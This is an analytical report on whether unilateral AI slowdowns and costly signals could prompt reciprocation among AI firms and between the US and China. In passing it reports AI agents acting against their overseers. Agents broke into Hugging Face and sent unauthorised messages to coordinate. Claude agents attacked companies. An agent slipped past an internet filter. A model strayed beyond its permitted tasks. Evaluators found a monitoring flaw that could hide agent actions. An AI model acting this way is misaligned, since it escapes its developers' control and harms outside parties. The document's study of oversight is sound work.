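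A conditional pledge takes effect only when others join, so the initiator gives up nothing if they refuse. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a different kind of commitment, under which a developer must have certain protections in place once its model reaches a certain ability, whatever its rivals do. An enforceable conditional pledge could work even in the prisoner's dilemma. If neither side has to slow until both have signed, each is choosing between mutual slowing, worth 4, and mutual racing, worth 2, so both should sign, even if they would exploit a rival that slowed alone.

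Without enforcement, a conditional pledge commits its maker to very little. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches dismisses it as one "that never has to be kept". Requiring everyone to join also makes failure likely. If each of five rivals independently has a 70% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 17%, but the chance that at least three join is 84%. A lower threshold makes the pledge more meaningful, though it leaves those who join exposed to competition from those who don't.

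The pledge also needs someone other than its author to decide whether its conditions have been met. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* notes that companies can change their voluntary safety policies at will and judge their own compliance. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safety rules by the time its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company revised this promise before releasing a model at the lower level in 2025. Anthropic had set some thresholds for the next level, but not the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

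Even a conditional statement without legal force may reveal something about a company's motives. thezvi wants Amodei to say, assuming he believes it, that an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. A leader who planned to exploit others' restraint could say the same. But if a leader refuses to endorse even a pause that binds everyone, rivals have reason to think that more than the fear of losing keeps the company from stopping.

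The most direct solution is a step that costs only an exploiter, such as the refundable deposit described earlier. But the deposit has to exceed what an exploiter hopes to gain, and nobody knows how much that is. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News. A company with that much money might be willing to lose a $1 billion deposit in exchange for a lasting lead.

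### A hypothetical five-rung ladder

The following hypothetical plan combines these ideas for a developer with one main rival. The developer trains a new frontier model every four months, and each model makes research 1.2 times as fast as it was with the previous model.

| Rung | Initiator's step | Trigger for moving up | Waiting time | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish incident reports and the start date of the next large training run; invite the rival to test released models | The rival takes a comparable step, or the waiting time ends | Two months | Withdraw the rival's test access if it misuses it |
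| 2 | Let an evaluator check training records and publish answers to agreed yes-or-no questions | The rival admits its own evaluator, or the waiting time ends | Two months | Stay on this rung until the rival's evaluator has proper access |
| 3 | Adopt a 14-day bar, checked by the evaluator | The rival completes the same bar for one model, and its evaluator confirms it | Four months, renewable twice | Suspend the bar for one model, then offer it again |
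| 4 | Delay the next large training run by six weeks | Both sides complete the delay | Six weeks, with a check after two | Start the run at once and return to rung 3 |
| 5 | Adopt a 60-day bar and an absolute cap on capability computing | Both complete the term, then ask for a law that covers every frontier developer | Six months, renewable | Lift the cap and return to rung 2 |

The initiator takes the first three rungs even if the rival doesn't respond, because three 14-day bars would delay it by only about seven days in a year. It moves to rung 4 only after the rival has completed rung 3, and restarts its training run if the rival hasn't begun its own delay by the two-week check. If the rival stops responding, the initiator therefore loses about 21 days in total. This gives the initiator a stopping point, which Osgood's advice lacked.

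A rival that secretly trained throughout the six weeks could increase the loss to about 49 days. An initiator with a lead smaller than 49 days should shorten the delay on rung 4 or stay on rung 3. Before responding to suspected cheating, the initiator should give the rival two weeks to explain and correct the problem, since either side can make a mistake. It keeps its evaluator whatever happens, because it will need a trusted witness if it wants to try again.

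The largest risk is the move from rung 3 to rung 4. An exploiter could complete a 14-day bar, losing about two days, and then cheat during the six-week delay, so its good record on rung 3 would be weak evidence that it would comply on rung 4. The initiator could add a two-week training delay between the two rungs, but reaching rung 5 already takes nine and a half months if every waiting period runs once in full. In that time, developers improving at twice the earlier pace would make about 19 months of progress at the old rate, minus any slowing from the steps themselves.

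## Did AI companies answer each other's restraint in 2026?

AI companies answered each other's openness in 2026 more clearly than each other's slowdowns. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised the same that day. Both companies also paused or postponed training, but most of the pauses followed a security failure at the company that paused, so they are hard to attribute to a rival's example.

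### Pauses after the summer's security failures

In July, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei later took up. That month, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part and exchanged thousands of unauthorised messages to plan the attack, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude agents had attacked three companies after accidentally gaining internet access during a security exercise.

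Both companies slowed some of their work afterwards. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is steered by rewards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

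Each company had its own breach to deal with, and OpenAI said it paused to meet its own safety standards, so the dates alone do not show that one company answered the other. OpenAI also announced the slowdown only after it had begun, so rivals had no chance to prepare a response.

### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's promise to match it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

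In the essay, published on 12 September, he committed Anthropic alone to admitting embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

Anthropic's pledge was much closer to GRIT than the summer pauses were. The company announced it in advance, did not make it conditional on what others did, and chose something a rival could easily copy. But Amodei also asked governments to make other companies match it, whereas Osgood thought a voluntary response did more to soften an opponent.

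Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to UA.News. He pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Two days later, he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation to start, according to The Western Journal.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Musk's and Hassabis's statements were cheap talk. Altman's pledge tied his hands a little, because anyone could later compare the access OpenAI gave with what he had promised.

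### What the evaluators got

Both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

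Anthropic gives its evaluators three levels of access. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo published the most complete terms, so its arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

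| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information that is impractical to supply, risky for security or commercially valuable |
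| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute narrow redactions | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence for them |

If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms would make it difficult for a worried employee to tell Apollo about a hidden training run. But OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

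Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

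The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He is troubled that OpenAI presented it as part of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on independent safety assessments that six companies had signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

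OpenAI's narrower arrangement may still reveal problems that broader access would miss. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can choose its own priorities within that run. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz describe four assignments, none of which is about how fast OpenAI is improving its models, so a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI had slowed down.

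Anthropic's arrangement also has limits, since the company cut parts of METR's report on its speed. Even so, OpenAI only partly matched Anthropic. It gave less access than it had promised, and its terms give outsiders less information than Anthropic's do.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's next pause was broader than the one in August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. On either account, OpenAI paused because of its own systems' behaviour.

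The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to the tasks and systems it had permission to work on. The company gave up a product launch as well as training time.

OpenAI stopped more than the affected run, which counts in its favour. But its other models may have used the same network controls, in which case the company had good reason to stop them while it fixed the fault. OpenAI doesn't seem to have told rivals what response it wanted.

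OpenAI paused less than two weeks after Altman publicly agreed that AI development should be paced. Continuing to train after another escape would then have embarrassed him, so Amodei's essay may have influenced how much training OpenAI stopped, though this is a guess. The agent's escape is enough to explain why OpenAI stopped the affected run.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) better and do more work on alignment before it started pre-training.

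Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and the teams that run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Moving these employees makes the delay more credible, because they would otherwise have been building more capable models. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters are useful for security but will also protect its trade secrets from competitors.

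Six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company led by three months, losing the full six weeks would use up nearly half of its lead.

Anthropic will probably lose less than that. UA.News reports that the company continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. If they made up for a third of the six weeks, Anthropic would lose four weeks. It can also keep launching products from its stock of unreleased models.

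Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. That condition depends only on Anthropic's own work, whereas under GRIT a larger step would depend on reciprocation. His essay was also mainly about legislation. He believes only a law can make every company comply, so he was seeking a response from Congress more than from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reply

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published a statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model. Altman called the proposal "a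 high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI did not announce a delay. It pointed out that it had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause had lasted. It also complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A conditional cooperator would make this complaint, but so could an exploiter looking for an excuse not to slow further.

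Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published its perplexity scores and called for common limits based on them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Reuters' report on the proposal mentioned no response from other AI companies. OpenAI could reasonably think that it, too, was waiting for an answer.

The two companies' proposals came at about the same time, and both would let safeguards determine when a developer may pass a threshold of ability. But according to UA.News, Amodei wants a government agency to set and enforce the thresholds, while OpenAI's statement doesn't specify the government's role or the consequences for a company that breaks the rules.

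It is too early to know whether Google, SpaceXAI or Meta will match Anthropic's delay. A company with no large training run planned before January has nothing equivalent to postpone, and a company that has one planned may need several weeks to change its plans. Releasing a new model in December also wouldn't show that a developer had decided to keep racing, because the model would normally have finished pre-training before Anthropic announced the delay.

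### How the moves compare

The table grades the main moves on the features that matter in GRIT and costly signalling theory. The grades are judgements, and the last column covers only the public response up to early December.

| Move | Announced in advance? | Costly? | Can rivals check it? | Matched in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | No | Moderately, two weeks of some training | No | No clear match |
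| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, 12 September | Yes | A little, in staff time and risk of leaks | Yes, from what evaluators publish | Partly, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models and shelves a release, September | No | Yes, in training time and sales | Only that the model is missing | No clear match |
| OpenAI admits four assessors, 16 November | Yes, by Altman's pledge | A little | Partly | This was the answer to Anthropic |
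| OpenAI publishes perplexity scores, 22 November | No | A little, in commercial secrecy | No | No clear match |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training, 30 November | Only near the end of the month when the run was due | Yes, up to six weeks of progress or more | Only if an evaluator confirms the dates | Not by OpenAI; too early for the others |
| OpenAI proposes evolving limits, 30 November | A proposal without a date | No | Nothing to check yet | Too early |

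OpenAI matched the least demanding of Anthropic's promises that a rival could check. It is less clear what would have happened if either company had used graduated reciprocation (GRIT) to slow down, because neither announced a training slowdown in advance and invited rivals to choose a step in return. Anthropic's 14-day bar comes closest, but it was only days old in early December.

Anthropic's delay is the most convincing slowdown in the table because, by Amodei's account, the company had no incident to respond to. But rivals have to take Anthropic's word that it had planned to start in November, unless they already knew of that date. METR might be able to confirm the plan from training schedules and chip bookings. A short public statement from METR would make the delay more credible than another essay from Amodei would.

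### Reciprocation or shared pressures?

Altman's September pledge is the best evidence that one company answered another. He made it on the day Amodei published his essay, agreed with Amodei by name and promised the same step, so the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The work behind the pledge had started earlier. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research each had a researcher at OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, internal documents and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR had also begun assessing Anthropic's research speed on 12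 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. Both companies were already admitting outside evaluators, so Amodei's essay may have influenced when OpenAI made a public promise more than whether it would let evaluators in.

Political pressure probably affected how OpenAI kept the promise. ITPro concludes that politics forced OpenAI to act, since the company linked its assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. California also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Mowshowitz says that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit the assessors. He is right that the law didn't require it, because the accord is voluntary, but the lawsuit over OpenAI's safety culture gave the company an obvious reason to bring in independent experts.

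Amodei cites the accord as a sign of progress across the industry before he turns to Anthropic's next steps. If he had been following GRIT, he would naturally have mentioned OpenAI's partial match. It seems more likely that Anthropic judged the danger for itself and would have delayed its model whatever OpenAI did about evaluators.

Staff may have influenced both companies. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This process, which he calls a "race to the top", can spread restraint without increasing trust, because rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. Rivals also have a reason to copy only as much as recruits will notice, which fits the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms. thezvi adds that candidates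 may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

Competition for staff could also encourage delays, if enough researchers want to work for a company that slows down. But a delay probably costs a rival far more than office space for six evaluators, so the rival would have to be much more worried about recruitment to agree to a delay.

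A wish to attract investors is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's delay. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was marketing for the company's flotation. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, so the announcement can't have helped to sell them. The company may have had a political motive. According to UA.News, Anthropic had been promoting a bill in Congress, and a company can argue for a rule more easily if it already follows part of it.

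Reciprocation and shared pressures can also work together. The summer's incidents gave both companies reason to want more outside scrutiny, and Amodei then promised it first, much as Bush did with nuclear cuts in his 1991 speech.

How much credit Anthropic's pledge deserves depends on how likely OpenAI was to admit assessors by December without it, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. Suppose the pledge raised the chance from 60% to 80%. There would then be a one-in-four chance (20/80) that OpenAI admitted assessors because of the pledge. If the pledge instead raised the chance from 20% to 80%, that figure would be three in four (60/80).

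### What evidence would decide it

A delay by a company with no recent incident would be the most useful evidence of reciprocation. If OpenAI postponed a training run early in 2027, with no new breach, lawsuit or legal duty to explain it, reciprocation would become much more plausible. The case would be stronger if OpenAI gave the old and new dates and named Anthropic's delay as a reason.

Comparing companies would help separate the accord's influence from that of Altman's pledge. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also signed the accord. If it explains OpenAI's decision to admit assessors, those companies should admit similar ones at about the same time. If they don't, the reason is more likely specific to OpenAI, but it could be the company's lawsuit and record of incidents as easily as Altman's pledge to match Anthropic.

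The companies' decisions after January will also help show whether they are responding to each other. If Anthropic extends its delay and a rival then postpones a run of its own, the rival may be responding to Anthropic. If OpenAI becomes more cautious while Anthropic speeds up again, OpenAI probably has its own reasons. One such change could be chance, so observers would need to see the pattern several times.

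Internal documents could provide more direct evidence by showing what executives discussed before they acted. California's lawsuit might make some of them public, as earlier litigation did with Sutskever's testimony about OpenAI's board. Emails from the days before Altman's pledge could show whether OpenAI already planned to make a similar promise. Records from late November could show whether anyone at OpenAI seriously considered matching Anthropic's delay.

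METR may be able to supply evidence sooner because it has agreements with both companies. It could ask each company to record the planned start date of its next large training run. METR could later confirm whether the date had changed and, if so, when the company decided to change it and whether that was before or after a rival's announcement. OpenAI would first have to widen METR's assignment, since the terms it announced in November cover alignment and monitoring.

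## Could one nation's restraint start a chain between the United States and China?

A government can slow every developer in its territory with a single rule, which no company can do. But a rival has more reasons to doubt restraint by a state than by a company, and misjudging a state's restraint could lead to war.

An American president can cancel a predecessor's limits on AI soon after taking office, so China's leaders have to judge the next administration as well as the present one. American officials have a similar problem with China, where a small group of leaders can change policy in private.

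A rival may also treat a country's companies as arms of its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the success of AlphaGo, a program built by the private company Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. The American military has since awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million, which makes the companies look less independent. Beijing might give Washington no credit for Anthropic's six-week delay while other American developers carry on, yet blame Washington for an accident at any of them.

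Such accidents have already crossed borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if an American agent got into important Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate.

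Military rivalry makes misjudgements more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that governments can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and each could enter a war expecting to win.

### A promise not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define powerful AI as systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. A country that had such systems well before anyone else might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every important contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure that this is possible, but they worry that a rival who believed it was, even wrongly, might attack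 first and start a war.

Under their definition, a restrained state promises only not to use its AI to threaten another state's existence, and can develop AI as fast as it likes. They treat forgoing superintelligence and deliberately keeping a balance of AI capabilities as strategies separate from restraint. Their results may therefore not hold for a slowdown.

The promise faces two problems. One, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that present costs and habits may mean little to a state that has become far more powerful. For example, a deposit worth 1% of the American economy today would be worth only 0.1% of it if AI made the economy ten times as large. International pressure might also stop working on a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

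The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. New leaders may be more aggressive, and current leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No American official has ever held that much power, so an adversary can't tell from any official's record how they would use it.

Patell and Guest work out how much type shift a rival can tolerate. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, *V* what it would lose if the United States later used AI against it, and *p* the chance that a restrained American government turns aggressive. The rival does better to stay at peace if

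*pV* ≤ *c*, which means *p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If war would be a loss of 10 for China and American domination a loss of 50, China should tolerate up to a 20% chance of domination rather than go to war. Suppose each American presidential election has a 12% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power. The promise is good enough over one election, but over two the chance rises to 23%, which is too high.

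### Which costs could make the promise credible?

Patell and Guest find that two of the four kinds of cost described earlier fail in their model. Suppose war would also cost the United States 10, and that dominating China would be worth 30 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay a sunk cost of up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 40, because it would avoid the war and gain the chance to dominate, so it can match any sunk cost a restrained government would pay. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since a government pays them whatever it does later.

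Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. If the United States would lose more than 30 by using AI against China, even an aggressive government would hold back, so China wouldn't need to find out which kind of government it faced. Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain, and other states might no longer be able to impose a penalty.

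Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Because the chips would remain useful, they could stay abroad indefinitely, which avoids the question of when to return the deposit. But a politically acceptable deposit may be too small to restrain an aggressive government, which might also take it back by force. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing treasured historical objects, because AI would not make them more plentiful.

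A stronger kind of promise, called a foreclosure guarantee, would make it difficult or impossible for a country to do what its rival fears. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that have them but refuse to use them against another country. Such guarantees face several obstacles.

- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
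- A rival would have to check the known systems and also satisfy itself that there were no secret ones.
- Ordinary scientific research by AI could lead to weapons even if the AI itself refused to attack anyone.
- A safe system might help to build a successor without the same limits.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that physically can't fire unless an enemy has attacked, and a switch that would cut power to military data centres if the United States struck first. They accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

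The near-term proposals are more modest. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, Congress could take more control over decisions to use force, and the president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Each measure would be weak alone, and some could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might lead a rival to think such weapons were coming.

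These weak measures may still be enough, because a real rival would not know whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States would be the one to get it, or whether Washington would use it against others. If China were certain of the first two, it could tolerate only the 20% chance of aggression calculated above. If it instead put each of the first two at 60%, the chance of a decisive American advantage would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and China could put the chance of aggression as high as 56% and still prefer peace. If China also expects the American advantage to be temporary, a promise has to last only until China catches up.

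### Which results carry over to slowing down?

The finding about sunk costs changes most, because a slowdown reduces the advantage that an aggressive government wants. Suppose a long delay removes the American lead and lowers the payoff of either kind of American government by 8. An aggressive government would still accept the delay if the alternative were a war that lowered its payoff by 10, so China couldn't infer good intentions from the delay. But the United States would no longer have a lead to abuse. A slowdown can therefore reassure a rival without revealing anything about motives, though only if it uses up much of the lead.

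Type shift still applies to any promise about the future, because a new president could immediately lift a limit on training runs. But the new president couldn't recover the months of progress already given up. A rival can therefore rely more on completed delays than on promised ones, which supports Osgood's advice to keep taking steps.

Escrow would suit a slowdown well in theory. If the United States started a forbidden training run, the host country could disconnect the American chips it held, and the lost computing power would itself slow the run. But American policy is moving away from placing chips abroad. In November 2026 President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

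Uncertainty also helps, because a slowdown makes the United States less likely to gain a decisive advantage first. If an American delay lowered China's estimate of that chance from 60% to 40%, China could tolerate an 83% chance of aggression instead of 56%. But a government that doubts AI's military importance has less reason both to fear American progress and to accept limits on its own.

The biggest difference is that Patell and Guest need China only to refrain from attacking, which it has strong reasons to do anyway, whereas reciprocation would require China to give up some of its own progress. A signal strong enough to prevent a war might be much too weak to persuade China to do that.

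### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and opened a new dialogue in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place during a round of trade negotiations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names the chairs as Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier.

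| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | Officials hold the first exchange of the new AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States |
| 25 September | After President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announces a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 10 November | Bessent says the two sides expect to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release |
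| 16 November | The American Commerce Department tightens limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI |
| 27 November | Date set for the next round of the dialogue |

The September announcement promised another exchange by November, according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but it is unclear whether officials held the round of talks planned for 27 November.

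None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Eight weeks later he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ notes that he gave no details. He also told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) His change of tone may be welcome in Beijing, but it also shows how quickly American policy can shift.

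The most specific result from Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Bessent described it on American television, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, so it provides little evidence about whether either country would slow down.

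Chinese officials also talk about control and cooperation more than pace. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese government's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that China was willing to continue the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

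A more detailed preview of the November round came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster. After speaking to people involved on both sides, its writer listed three likely subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared classification of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in wider exchanges that more countries could join. The article did not mention a slowdown, but it quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China while Washington moved more slowly.

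Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western researchers in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a limit could slow development if approval were hard to get. But scientists can't commit the Chinese state, and the statement did not propose that China act first.

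The incident channel is a sensible early step, but the two governments still have a lot to settle. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share with each other. His example was an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. A call through the channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other was training new models.

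The dialogue may be more useful for reassurance than its first results suggest. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk, but they think regular meetings can help with type shift by giving a rival fresh evidence of a government's intentions. However, this dialogue started inside trade talks, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Its chairs are also economic officials, while Patell and Guest are most concerned with military fears.

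### Export controls as a contrary signal

The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. The new limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence, and that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

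A Chinese official would have good reason to judge an American slowdown with these controls in mind. If the controls widened the American lead by three months every year, the United States could pause for three months a year without losing any of its lead. To the official, the pause would look like one made possible by holding China back. Osgood warned that threats and conciliatory gestures undermine each other, and here both would concern the same technology.

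Supporters of the controls can answer that a secure lead makes a pause possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, argues in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve talks on AI. The controls may therefore make it easier for Washington to take a first step, but make Beijing less likely to believe that step is sincere.

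Lifting the controls would be a risky solution because the United States couldn't recall the chips once it had sold them. Lifting them only for older chips might not even impress Beijing. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own chip industry. A promise to add no new controls for six months would be easier to reverse, and China could check it by reading American regulations. The promise would give China one less reason to dismiss a later American slowdown, though it wouldn't itself slow American AI.

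American officials disagree about the controls. KJZZ reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. An initiator following GRIT needs tight control over its own officials, because a rival that hears both views may not know which one is policy.

### Would China answer or pocket the gain?

The case for going first is strongest if China has not yet committed itself to a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, American restraint would only have to avoid provoking a large Chinese programme, which is much easier than stopping one. The paper also argues that by racing, the United States risks losing the race, provoking a war, or losing control of AI. American safety work would reduce the risk of losing control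 whatever China did.

On this view, reassuring China serves American interests. Patell and Guest point out that a preventive war would do extreme harm to the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximise its chance of winning a war with the Soviet Union.

The opposing case is that even a Chinese government acting in good faith, if it were cautious, would have a defensive reason to use an American slowdown to catch up, because the next American president might abandon it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be near the limit of what the relationship could support.

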